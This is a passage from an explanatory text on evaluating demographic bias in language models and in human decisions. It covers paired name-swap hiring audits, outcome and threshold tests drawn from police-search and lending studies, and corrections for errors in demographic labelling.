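This problem is milder than Simpson's paradox, which is what Paraschou and colleagues call it. In the strict paradox, both halves would have fallen while the pooled score rose. Here, scores on the clear questions rose too. For Llama, they gained about 20 points while the other half lost about 14, for an average gain of 3.

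The pooled gain also depends on BBQ's even split between the two kinds of question. If more than about 59% of the questions had been ambiguous, Llama's pooled score for physical appearance would have fallen. At 80%, it would have dropped from 59.7% to 52.3%. Nothing suggests that real users ask the two kinds equally often, so the separate scores are more useful than the average. Scoring the two kinds separately is safe because each question's type was fixed before the model answered.

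The loss doesn't necessarily mean that the models became more prejudiced, because any answer that names a person counts as wrong on an ambiguous question, whether it follows the stereotype or contradicts it. The training may have made the models more willing to name someone in questions about appearance, which would raise their scores on clear questions and lower them on ambiguous ones. Checking how often the wrong answers matched the stereotype would help show whether prejudice had increased.

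Invalid answers affect the size of Mistral's loss as well. Before the training, some of its replies weren't a single letter as instructed, and the scores leave those replies out. It gave valid answers to 757 of the 788 ambiguous questions about appearance before training and to 787 afterwards. Counting the invalid answers as wrong reduces its loss from 11.0 points to 7.6. Llama gave valid answers to all 788 both times, so its loss is 14.3 points either way.

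## Comparing matched prompts instead of populations

An evaluator who wants to know whether a model treats men and women alike can avoid choosing a reference population by running a paired test. The evaluator writes a case, such as a job application, and gives it to the model twice, changing only the signal of the applicant's group. The signal may be a name, a pronoun or a plain statement of gender or race. The evaluator then repeats this with many cases and averages the differences:

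effect of the signal = average over all cases of (answer with signal A − answer with signal B)

Here a model rates four applications from 1 to 5, in a separate conversation each time:

| Application | Woman's name | Man's name | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | +1 |

The woman's name adds half a point on average. As in the loan test described earlier, the evaluator doesn't need to know how many women apply. Their qualifications don't matter either, because every application appears once under each name and its quality cancels out when the two scores are subtracted. The Lyft study of speeding tickets needed drivers of different races travelling at the same speed, but someone testing a model can write the matching case.

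A paired test can't measure which demographic groups a model depicts when the prompt leaves the group open, because the evaluator specifies the group in each prompt. A model could make every chef in its stories a woman and still give the same rating to a man and a woman with identical CVs.

Gadhia and colleagues studied both kinds of behaviour in OLMo 3. They collected stories in which the model chose the worker's gender, and 9,600 more in which the prompt stated it. When the prompt stated the gender, the later training stages made stories about men much more varied, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations, but stories about women only slightly more varied or not measurably so. That difference largely disappeared when the model chose the gender, although its choices then showed the excess of women described earlier. An evaluator who ran only one of the two tests would have missed one of these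 results.

### Separating bias from differences between applicants

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, compared groups of real applicants and then ran a paired test on the same applications. They took the résumés and interview transcripts of 801 people who had applied to teach in a large Texas school district, and had GPT-3.5 rate each person from 1 to 5. They began with the impact ratio, which New York City requires in audits of hiring software:

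impact ratio = share of one group selected ÷ share of the comparison group selected

If only a rating of 5 counted as selection, GPT-3.5 selected Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White applicants. If a 4 was enough, it selected White applicants more often, and if a 3 was enough, the rates were nearly equal. These estimates were imprecise, but a larger sample wouldn't have shown whether the model was biased, because the groups may have differed in qualifications.

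The researchers then made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four races and two genders. They changed the name, title and pronouns, and removed other clues, such as a mention of a husband. The eight models they tested generally rated the women's versions moderately higher than the men's, and the Black, Hispanic and Asian versions moderately higher than the White ones. Qualifications can't explain these differences, since all eight versions share them. GPT-3.5 showed similar differences when the researchers replaced the racially diverse district with a mostly White one in West Virginia, which suggests that it wasn't just favouring teachers who matched the district.

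Gaebler and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for other jobs or applicants. They also call the test conservative, because it detects only a response to the signals that the evaluator changes. For example, a model might take one point off the rating of anyone who has had a career break. If 30% of women and 10% of men have had one, and the applicants are otherwise equal, women's average rating will be 0.2 points lower than men's. The paired test would find no difference, because the break stays in the application when the name changes. Penalising career breaks may or may not be fair, but an evaluator who ran only the paired test would miss the gap it causes.

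Something like this could have happened in Texas. When the researchers removed names and pronouns from the real applications, the impact ratios hardly changed, and the remaining text still predicted race and gender quite accurately. An employer therefore needs to compare real applicants as well as run the paired test. Neither method shows which ratings were right, because that would require data on how the applicants performed as teachers.

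### Results that point in opposite directions

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) was an early large test of this kind from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The researchers wrote prompts for 70 decisions, such as whether to approve a mortgage or grant parole. They inserted every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, which made 9,450 prompts, and compared Claude 2.0's answers for each combination with its answers for a 60-year-old White man.

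Claude 2.0 was more likely to answer "yes" for women, non-binary people and people who weren't White, and less likely for people over 60. The racial differences were much smaller when the prompt gave a name instead of stating the person's race, and for Black names the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Telling the model that discrimination is illegal removed most of the differences. Tamkin and colleagues used a language model to help write the decisions, and they acknowledge that this may have skewed the range of cases.

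Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models released between 2023 and 2026. They took 6,006 US job adverts and built four pairs of applicants for each, or 24,024 pairs per model. Both applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The model saw one applicant at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. With such answers, only the pairs that got different answers affect the result:

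difference = (pairs with a "yes" for the White name only − pairs with a "yes" for the Black name only) ÷ all pairs

For GPT-3.5-turbo, this was (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names by 0.37 to 3.01 points, although two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four showed no clear difference.

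Names changed the answer more often than these net figures suggest. Llama 3.1 8B, which had the largest difference in favour of Black names, gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total. Most of those changes cancelled out, and some may have been reactions to particular names rather than to race.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of bias reversed between generations of models. None of the later models gave White names an advantage, but GPT-3.5-turbo is the only older model in the comparison. In the Texas audit, GPT-3.5 favoured minority applicants. The two teams may have used different versions of it, and they used different jobs, applications and questions. Results from other audits also conflict. *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* found that models favoured White women's names in hiring, while a review in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain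 Management?* (2026) describes an audit in which Black women got the least favourable advice across 42 prompt templates.

### How the choice of cases brings back a population

You don't need a reference population to show that a model treats the same application differently under two names. But to average the results from many applications, you have to decide how much each kind should count. For example, if a female name adds 4 points to an applicant's score in care jobs and subtracts 4 in technical jobs, the average effect is zero when both kinds of job count equally and positive when care jobs count more.

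| Mix of cases | Calculation | Average effect of a female name |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | (4 − 4) ÷ 2 | 0 |
| Three care jobs to one technical job | (3 × 4 − 4) ÷ 4 | +2 |
| One care job to three technical jobs | (4 − 3 × 4) ÷ 4 | −2 |

The model behaves the same way in every row. The average of 0 is the most misleading because the name affects the output for every job. As with the earlier prompts about engineers and nurses, the evaluator should report the result for each kind of job. An average is useful to an employer if its weights match the jobs that employer is filling.

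The effect of gender depends on the job in real models too. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, gave several open models 332,044 Indian job adverts and asked them to choose between two equally qualified applicants, Mr. X and Ms. X, rather than rate applicants one at a time. The models tended to choose women less often in male-dominated fields such as construction, and more often in fields such as personal care.

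The researchers then adjusted each model's decision rule so that it chose women for half of the adverts. The jobs it gave women still differed from those it gave men, by 0.21 to 0.38 on the same scale as total variation distance. A model can therefore choose equal numbers of men and women overall but choose them for different jobs.

The average also depends on how clear-cut the cases are. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 11 models assign priorities to emergency calls. They changed one detail at a time, such as whether the caller described a suspect as a Black man. These details mattered mainly when the call left the seriousness of the incident unclear, and their effects ran in opposite directions in different scenarios.

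One of the five scenarios on religious appearance was a hostage-taking at the highest priority level, which accounts for less than 0.01% of real calls. Averaging the five scenarios equally gives it a weight of 20%. If religious appearance hardly affects the priority of such an obvious emergency, including it pulls the average effect towards zero.

### What else a name signals

Names carry information about class and age as well as race and gender. If the Black names on an evaluator's list suggest a poorer background than the White ones do, a difference in ratings could be a response to class. Age causes a similar problem. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses separate lists of names popular in the 1980s and the 2010s. Comparing a Jennifer with a Liam would change the applicant's likely age as well as their gender. Stating the same age in both applications, as Gao and colleagues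 did, helps with this.

*AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of test cases for hiring and other decisions, has five names for each combination of race and gender. It reuses surnames for men and women of the same race, so that changing gender mostly changes only the first name. It also repeats the analysis leaving out one name at a time, which shows whether a single name is responsible for the result. That check can't separate race from class if most of the names on a list suggest the same class.

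Evaluators can also signal race through dialect, earlier conversations or a direct statement. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared these signals with first names in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two signals gave racial differences in clearly opposite directions. An evaluator who used only one signal would have got a result that differed from the majority of signals about a third of the time.

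Models don't always take a first name as a sign of race. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to infer the user's race, it identified Black users 99% of the time if the prompt stated their race, but only 9 to 36% of the time if it gave a typically Black first name. If changing the name has little effect on a model's output, the model may be fair or may have missed the signal. Gaebler and colleagues checked for this by asking their models to identify each applicant's race and gender, and the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time in most cases. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several signals and reporting the result for each one.

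### An audit in which none of 36 comparisons held up

The format of the question might also explain why audits disagree. In an earlier study of charitable aid, models favoured minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when they ranked requests side by side. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage.

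The study sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. For each field, it used 12 base applications under 40 different names. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, answered yes or no, or ranked four applications with ties allowed.

Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons, covering four groups (Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants) in three fields and three formats. None was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons, and the reversal didn't appear.

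Such a result is informative only if the test could have found a difference. The researchers therefore planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings and checked whether their analysis recovered them. It estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but it couldn't distinguish disparities of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. They also checked whether their data excluded differences as large as those in the aid study:

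| Format | Size in the aid study | Hiring | Lending | Triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 0.090 points | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Ranking | 0.067 positions | Excluded | Still possible | Still possible |

For hiring, the researchers collected extra rankings until they could rule out a penalty for Black applicants larger than 0.052 positions. For lending and triage, they could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.132 and 0.232 positions, respectively, so they could have missed a penalty as large as the one in the aid study.

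Smaller differences remain possible even in the formats marked "Excluded". Black names raised ratings by an estimated 0.047 points in hiring, equivalent to giving one applicant in 21 an extra point, and by an estimated 0.045 points in lending. Both margins of error lie just above zero before the correction for multiple comparisons, so the data fit either a slight preference for Black applicants or equal treatment.

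The results also don't cover rankings that forbid ties, which earlier audits used. The models always tied the four applications when only the names differed, but they also did so when only a hobby differed. All the evidence from rankings therefore comes from sets in which the applications varied in quality. Names were the only signal of race, and Vohra and Ravikiran didn't measure whether the models recognised it. The twelve applications per field may also include few borderline ones, where a name is most likely to matter.

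Being listed first also improved an applicant's rank, by 0.11 positions. This was nearly twice the largest effect of any demographic group, although the difference could be due to chance. Evaluators who use rankings should therefore place each group in every position equally often.

In one part of the study, a difference between applications looked like bias. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the hiring instructions, one version seemed to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points. But their schedule had put the Black names on weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for those with White names. When they compared the same applications under both wordings, the new wording changed the racial difference by only −0.01 points.

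### Whether an evaluator can change race and nothing else

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, objects that nobody can change an applicant's race while keeping everything else the same. If a Black applicant and a White applicant both list a high school diploma, an employer who knows about segregated and neglected schools may assume that they had different educations. Giving both applicants a diploma from a mostly White school could prompt other assumptions about the Black applicant. In Kohler-Hausmann's view, race partly consists of such social meanings, so two applications can match word for word without describing people who differ only in race.

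Kohler-Hausmann still accepts that these tests can provide evidence of discrimination, because most people agree that employers should treat applicants with the listed credentials alike, whatever their race. In her harder example, a man and a woman apply for jobs in identical skirts. If employers reject the man more often, the experiment alone doesn't show whether that is sex discrimination, because the answer also depends on what people think employers may fairly expect men and women to wear.

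Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, replies that the test needs to change only a signal of race, not race itself. It replaces a signal, such as a name, with one that a person of another race would plausibly have, and measures the response. He compares this with selling art. A researcher can't turn a forgery into an original, but could list an original as a forgery and see how much less buyers offer. The experiment is informative because such labels are usually accurate. Likewise, a name is useful only if it reliably indicates race outside the test. Weinberger agrees that deciding what counts as a signal of race, and why discrimination is wrong, takes social and moral judgement.

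Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) challenge the common assumption that the effect of perceived race is the same as discrimination. They argue that researchers need to state what they think race is and what fair treatment requires.

Weinberger's reply is enough to justify paired tests on a language model, because a model that screens written applications can respond to race only through signals in the text, and the evaluator can change those signals. Kohler-Hausmann's objection still affects how to interpret the result. An evaluator can report that certain names changed the ratings of certain applications by a measured amount, but calling that change bias also requires judging that the applications deserved the same rating under every name. That judgement is easy to defend for a software developer's CV, but harder for a list of symptoms, because the patient's sex can change which diagnosis is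 most likely.

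## Judging decisions by their outcomes

A paired test shows whether changing a name changes a model's rating of an application, but not which rating was right. An outcome test measures what happened after the decision. If the women a model recommends for a job do it better than the men it recommends, the model may have applied a higher standard to the women.

The economist Gary Becker developed this idea for bank loans. Researchers who studied mortgage lending usually compared how often banks approved minority and White applicants with similar incomes and credit histories. Becker (1993) argued in *Nobel Lecture* that they should instead check whether loans to minority borrowers were more profitable. A bank that discriminates against minority applicants rejects those whose loans would be barely profitable but accepts similar White applicants, so its loans to minority borrowers should earn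 more on average.

For police searches, success means finding contraband, such as drugs or weapons:

hit rate = searches that find contraband ÷ all searches

A low hit rate for one group suggests that officers search its members on weaker evidence. For loans and jobs, by contrast, a group with a high success rate may have faced a stricter standard.

The test avoids the main difficulty with population references. To interpret a difference in search rates, an evaluator must know how many people in each group gave officers grounds for a search. Calculating hit rates requires only records of the searches that took place, which police already keep.

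### Weapons and contraband in New York

In New York's 2006 stop records, frisked White pedestrians were 70% more likely to have a weapon than frisked Black pedestrians. By Becker's reasoning, officers were frisking Black pedestrians on weaker grounds. But Ridgeway reports that most of the difference in hit rates disappeared when RAND matched the stops on more than 25 features, including the suspected crime, time and place. Among pedestrians frisked or searched in similar circumstances, 6.4% of those who were White and 5.7% of those who were Black had contraband. For weapons alone, RAND found no racial difference.

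Because RAND matched on place, its comparison can't show whether officers used a lower standard in some neighbourhoods than in others.

Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016), in *Precinct or Prejudice?*, looked for differences within and between neighbourhoods in 760,502 New York stops for suspected weapon possession from 2008 to 2012. They counted weapons instead of arrests because officers have less discretion over whether they find a weapon than over whether they make an arrest. A lower arrest rate among stopped Black people could mean that officers stopped them on weak grounds, or that officers were too quick to arrest White people.

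Goel and colleagues used what officers recorded about each stop to estimate the chance of finding a weapon. In 43% of the stops from 2011 and 2012, that chance was 1% or less, and those stops disproportionately involved Black and Hispanic people. This was partly because officers used a lower standard for everyone in high-crime areas, especially public housing, where many residents are Black or Hispanic. But even after adjusting for location and other circumstances, the researchers found that Black and Hispanic people who were stopped were less likely than White people to have a weapon. RAND had found no such difference, but it used data from an earlier year and included stops for every kind of suspected crime.

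### Why one threshold can produce two success rates

Suppose a résumé screener advances every applicant who has at least a 50% chance of succeeding in the job. Each applicant in Group A has either a 30% or a 90% chance, and each applicant in Group B has either a 30% or a 60% chance.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a 30% chance | 50 | 50 |
| Applicants with a higher chance | 50 (at 90%) | 50 (at 60%) |
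| Applicants who advance | 50 | 50 |
| Of those, the number who succeed | 45 | 30 |
| Success rate | 90% | 60% |

The outcome test suggests that Group A faced a stricter standard, although the screener used the same threshold for everyone. Researchers call this problem infra-marginality. Becker's argument applies to applicants at the margin, who are only just accepted, but the test averages over everyone accepted, including people far above the threshold.

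The test can even identify the wrong group as the one facing the stricter threshold. If the screener required a 40% chance of success from Group A and a 55% chance from Group B, the same people would advance and the success rates would still be 90% and 60%. The test would still suggest that Group A faced the stricter threshold, although Group B did.

This could easily happen with real applicants. Group A's résumés might come from schools and employers whose records predict performance well, which makes strong candidates easier to identify. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives a parallel explanation for police searches. Innocent drivers who expect discrimination may act as nervously as guilty ones, so officers find it harder to tell them apart.

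Comparing search rates as well as hit rates doesn't always solve the problem. Simoiu and colleagues constructed two scenarios with exactly the same search and hit rates but different thresholds:

| | Red drivers | Blue drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Search rate in both scenarios | 71% | 64% |
| Hit rate in both scenarios | 39% | 44% |
| Search threshold in scenario 1 | 30% | 35% |
| Search threshold in scenario 2 | 30% | 25% |

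In both scenarios, officers search red drivers more often and find contraband on them less often, which looks like discrimination against red drivers. In scenario 2, however, officers require less evidence to search blue drivers than red drivers. Blue drivers' chances of carrying contraband vary much more in that scenario, so many are clearly low-risk and others clearly high-risk.

### Estimating the threshold itself

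Simoiu and colleagues developed the threshold test to estimate the standard that officers apply to each group. For each traffic stop, the test requires the driver's race, the police department, whether officers carried out a search, and whether they found contraband.

The statistical model assumes that an officer estimates the probability *p* that a driver has contraband and searches if *p* is at least *t*, the department's threshold for that race. For each race in each department, this gives:

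search rate = share of drivers with *p* of at least *t*

hit rate = average *p* among drivers with *p* of at least *t*

For each racial group in each department, the records give these two rates, but the model has three unknowns: the average of *p* among all the drivers, how spread out *p* is, and the threshold. With 100 departments and four groups, there are 800 known rates and 1,200 unknowns, so the rates would fit many different answers.

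Simoiu and colleagues reduced the unknowns to 606 by assuming that the average and the spread each combine one effect for race with another for the department. For example, the model allows for drivers in one city being more likely to carry contraband than drivers in another, but it doesn't fit an independent average for each race in each city. The model also pulls estimates for departments with few stops towards the statewide average.

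They applied the test to 4.5 million stops by North Carolina's 100 largest local police departments from 2009 to 2014.

| Drivers | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated threshold | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% | 14 to 16% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% | 3 to 10% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% | 5 to 8% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% | 11 to 16% |

The hit rates for Black and White drivers differ by only 3 percentage points, but the estimated threshold for Black drivers is less than half the threshold for White drivers. For Asian drivers, the lower hit rate suggests discrimination, but the estimated threshold is close to that for White drivers.

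In Raleigh, officers searched 4% of Black drivers and 2% of White drivers, and found contraband in 16% and 13% of those searches, respectively. The outcome test suggests discrimination against White drivers because their hit rate was lower, but the threshold test suggests discrimination against Black drivers, with thresholds of 6% for Black drivers and 9% for White drivers.

Simoiu and colleagues admit it's hard to know which result is right, but they offer a plausible explanation for the higher hit rate. Stops of Black drivers in Raleigh were three times as likely to lead to a search prompted by an officer seeing suspected contraband. Across the state data, such searches find contraband 52% of the time, so they could raise the average hit rate even if officers also search other Black drivers on weak evidence.

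The model closely reproduced the real search and hit rates, but this is limited support for its thresholds because different thresholds can produce the same rates, as in the example of the red and blue drivers. A more useful check replaced race with the day of the week or the season, where no large difference should exist, and the test found only small ones.

The exact thresholds are less certain than their order. When the researchers counted only searches based on probable cause, a stricter legal standard, and left out those that might reflect a driver's probation status, the thresholds rose to 40% for White drivers, 38% for Asian drivers, 21% for Hispanic drivers and 8% for Black drivers. The records also don't include which crime an officer suspected. Officers might reasonably search on weaker evidence if they suspect a more serious crime, and that could look like racial discrimination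 in the test results.

### Combining decision rates with success rates

In *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2025) criticise the threshold test because its estimates depend on the exact form of the model. Their alternative, the robust outcome test, uses only each group's decision rate and success rate. It indicates discrimination against a group of loan applicants if the bank approves them less often than other applicants and those it approves repay more often. For police searches, it indicates discrimination if officers search a group more often but find contraband less often. Any other combination is inconclusive.

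This rule gives the right answer when the share of applicants who belong to a given group only rises or only falls as the chance of repayment rises. For example, Group A might be 60% of applicants with a low chance of repayment, 50% of those with a medium chance and 40% of those with a high chance.

The condition guarantees that, under a single threshold, the group with better chances overall has approval and repayment rates at least as high as the other group's. If one group has a lower approval rate but a higher repayment rate, the bank must therefore have held it to a higher threshold. The evaluator doesn't need to know which group has the better chances, because a higher threshold is the only way the group with worse chances could repay more often or the group with better chances could be approved less often.

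The résumé example does not meet this condition. Suppose that 40 of Group A's 100 applicants have a 90% chance of success, 60 of Group B's 100 have a 60% chance, and everyone else has a 30% chance. If the screener applies a 50% threshold to both groups, it advances 40 people from Group A and 60 from Group B, with success rates of 90% and 60%. The robust test then wrongly indicates discrimination against Group A. The condition fails because Group A makes up 60% of the applicants with a 30% chance, none of those with a 60% chance, and all of those with a 90% chance.

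*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024), the preprint of the same paper, gives a similar warning about lending. In its example, a bank applies the same threshold to both groups and approves 50% of one and 38% of the other, with repayment rates of 62% and 67%, respectively. The test fails because the bank can predict repayment much more easily in the group with fewer approvals.

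To see whether the condition is realistic, Gaebler and Goel estimated individual chances from data on online loans, bail decisions, police searches and law school admissions. It held approximately in all four. They then used these estimates to simulate decisions with many pairs of thresholds. When the robust test gave a result, it was almost always correct, while the ordinary outcome test often identified the favoured group as the victim of discrimination.

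Gaebler and Goel also applied the robust test to 2.8 million stops by 56 California police agencies in 2022. The test indicated discrimination against Black people in searches by 33 agencies and against Hispanic people in searches by 32. Nearly all the other results were inconclusive. The ordinary outcome test suggested that about a third of the agencies discriminated against White people compared with Black people. The researchers couldn't check the condition directly, because officers recorded many details only when they carried out a search.

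An inconclusive result doesn't rule out discrimination, because the robust test often misses small or moderate differences in search thresholds when one group is much more likely than the other to carry contraband. In North Carolina, search and hit rates both pointed to discrimination against Black drivers in 57 of the 100 departments, and against White drivers in one. The robust test would therefore be inconclusive in the other 42, including Raleigh. The threshold test found lower thresholds for Black drivers in nearly all 100, but it relies on stronger assumptions.

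### Starr's objection to hit rates

For Starr, equality means that people who behave the same way face the same chance of a stop. Hit rates don't measure this. In the earlier invented example, police treat people with the same conduct alike, but Group A has twice as many offenders as Group B. The hit rate is 53% for Group A (50 of 95 stops) and 34% for Group B (25 of 72.5), so an outcome test would suggest that police are harsher towards Group B.

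In the second version of that example, police are more lenient with Group B. Stops of the group's offenders and non-offenders both fall by about a third, so its hit rate stays at 34% and the test still suggests that police are harsher towards Group B.

Starr also rejects the economic theory that some researchers use to justify the test. In that theory, unbiased officers search whichever group has the higher hit rate, and members of that group respond by committing fewer crimes until the rates are equal. Starr doubts that officers track hit rates by race or that potential offenders know their chances of being searched. Under the theory, officers may also target people by race if doing so produces more hits. US courts generally reject such reasoning, even when the generalisation about a group is accurate. In one case Starr cites, the Supreme Court struck down different drinking ages for men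 and women, despite evidence that young men drove drunk ten times as often.

Defenders of the newer tests have a good answer to part of this criticism, because neither the threshold test nor the robust test requires hit rates to become equal over time. Both check whether officers need less evidence to search one group than another, which is a reasonable question about equality. If police search one person on a 6% chance of finding contraband but require a 9% chance for someone else, the first person has grounds to complain.

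But equal thresholds don't guarantee equality in Starr's sense. In the first résumé example, 60 people in Group A could succeed in the job, and the screener rejects 15 of them. In Group B, 45 could succeed, and the screener also rejects 15. A capable applicant has a 75% chance of advancing in Group A but a 67% chance in Group B. The screener requires the same evidence from everyone, but that evidence is less useful for identifying capable people in Group B. An evaluator has to decide whether fairness means equal standards of evidence or equal chances for equally capable people.

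The newer tests also don't rule out the use of race. In Gaebler and Goel's framework, the estimate of someone's chance of success can take their group into account. A model could lower its estimate for every woman because fewer women had succeeded in the past, and then apply one threshold to everyone. If the estimates were accurate, this would count as equal treatment. A paired test would detect the difference, because the same application would get a lower score with a woman's name.

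An outcome test can detect other problems that a paired test misses, such as the penalty for career breaks in the earlier example. If breaks do not affect performance and women take more of them, women may have to be stronger than men to advance, and the women who advance might then perform better than the men.

### Testing models that screen, triage or flag

An evaluator can run an outcome test on a model only if the model's decisions concern real cases and later evidence shows whether each decision was right.

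| Use | Decision to test | A possible measure of success | Where outcomes are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Advance an applicant | Good performance in the job | Applicants whom the employer didn't hire |
| Medical triage | Send a patient for urgent care | Doctors confirm an urgent condition | Patients who wait and never return |
| Content moderation | Flag a text | Independent reviewers find that it breaks a rule | Texts that nobody reviews |

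A decision shouldn't affect the measure used to judge it. If a model sends a patient with a heart attack to hospital and treatment saves them, their recovery doesn't mean the referral was unnecessary. The diagnosis on arrival is a better measure of whether the patient needed to go than survival is.

Wrongly flagging a text does harm, so moderation is comparable to a police search. The safety filter in the earlier example flagged texts about Group A twice as often as texts about Group B, but 25% of its flags for Group A were correct, compared with 50% for Group B. If the robust test's condition holds, this indicates that the filter required less evidence to flag texts about Group A.

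A model's decisions are in some ways easier to evaluate than a police officer's. An evaluator can save every decision, including rejections, so decision rates are easy to calculate. If the model gives scores, the evaluator can also compare people near the threshold. For example, if an employer advances every applicant rated 4 or 5, the evaluator can compare only those rated 4. This excludes applicants far above the threshold, although applicants with the same rating can still have different chances of success.

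The hiring audits described earlier can't supply these results because they have no data on job performance. Evaluators can compare invented characters with a reference population but can't run an outcome test on them, because the characters have no outcomes.

### Missing outcomes and biased records

Employers rarely learn how well the applicants they rejected would have done. Banks have the same problem, so Gaebler and Goel had to estimate repayment chances from people who had received loans. The ordinary outcome test doesn't require outcomes for rejected cases, which is part of its appeal. But an evaluator needs those outcomes to check the robust test's condition or to count the capable applicants a model rejected.

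Outcomes can also be missing for people the model accepted, because someone else makes the final decision. Suppose a model advances 100 men and 100 women, and 60 in each group would do the job well. Interviewers then hire 50 of the men, 30 of whom do well. They are stricter with women and hire only 30, of whom 24 do well. The success rates among those hired are 60% for men and 80% for women, so an evaluator might conclude that the model was stricter with women, when it was the interviewers who were.

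As with flagged texts, the most reliable solution is to collect outcomes for a random sample of all cases. For triage, doctors could examine a random sample of the patients the model gave low priority, in addition to those it marked as urgent. Hiring is harder, because the employer would have to give jobs to some applicants the model rejected.

Outcome records can be biased even when they are complete. Suppose an employer hires 100 men and 100 women whom a model selected using the same standard, and 70 in each group perform well. Managers rate all 70 of those men as successful but only 56 of the women. The recorded success rates are therefore 70% and 56%, which suggests that the model was too lenient with women. A developer who responded by raising the threshold for women would add to the disadvantage already caused by the managers' bias.

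Biased records can also hide discrimination. If the model had held women to a higher standard, 80 of the 100 women might have performed well. If managers overlooked ten of them, the recorded rate would be 70% for both groups and the test would not detect the higher standard. Starr raises the same problem with using arrests to measure hits, and suggests that automatic Breathalyser results may be more reliable because officers have little control over them.

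Even loan repayments can reflect earlier discrimination. If a bank charges women higher interest, more of them may struggle to repay, and their lower repayment rate could make the bank look lenient towards women. Becker's original test compares profits, which reflect both the extra interest and the missed payments.

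## Labelling the outputs, testing the gap and reporting it

After choosing a reference, an evaluator has to decide which of the model's characters count as women, or as Black. Pronouns usually show a character's gender but never race, while names give some information about both. *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025) tested GPT models using only the names of 263 users of the social network X. The models identified gender correctly for 94% of the users and race or ethnicity for 69%, and often confused Hispanic and White users.

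The evaluator can avoid guessing each character's group by making the model state it, but the list of options may affect the answer. Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, asked four models to describe a person and choose the person's sexual orientation from heterosexual, homosexual and bisexual. When the prompt gave only a common male name, GPT-4o mini chose homosexual or bisexual 93% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that listing the options may have led models to pick ones they wouldn't otherwise have chosen.

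### Accurate labels can give the wrong share

In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) tested labelling tools on 19,998 North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled only half of the voters in the four main racial and ethnic groups, but was right about 89% of those it labelled. It left 75% of Black voters unlabelled, compared with 18% of Hispanic voters. Its labels therefore implied that 9.7% of the sample was Black, when the true figure was 25%.

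Some tools return a probability for each race instead of a single label. If 60% of people with a certain surname are Black, an evaluator who gives 100 of them the most likely label counts 100 Black people, while one who adds up the probabilities counts 60. Pipal and colleagues added up the probabilities from a tool trained on voter records and came within 0.3 percentage points of the true Black share.

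An invented character has no self-reported race, so a name tool can only estimate the race of real people with that name. The estimate depends on whom the tool's data cover. *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* used first names from US mortgage applications, which greatly over-represent White people, and had to rescale the data to match the census.

If the software makes mistakes at a known rate, the evaluator can correct the share. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from 1978 that works for any label with two values:

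corrected share = (labelled share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For women, sensitivity is the proportion of women the software labels as women, and specificity is the proportion of men it labels as men. Suppose these are 95% and 90%, and the software labels 40% of the developers in a model's outputs as women. The corrected share is (0.40 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ 0.85, or about 35%. If women make up 20% of the workforce used for comparison, the correction reduces the gap from +20 points to about +15.

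The correction can reverse a small gap. If the software had labelled 21% of the developers as women, the corrected share would be about 13%, which turns a gap of +1 point into one of −7 points. Most of the developers are men, so even a 10% error rate among them wrongly adds many men to the count of women.

The evaluator estimates both rates by checking some stories by hand, which adds uncertainty. With 1,000 stories, of which 100 about women and 100 about men are checked, the method of Lee and colleagues gives a 95% interval of about 29% to 41% for the corrected share. Generating more stories without checking more would never bring the margin of error much below 5 points, so the evaluator should check more of them by hand. The checked stories also have to resemble the rest, because software that works well on American names may fail on Chinese ones.

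### When the categories don't match

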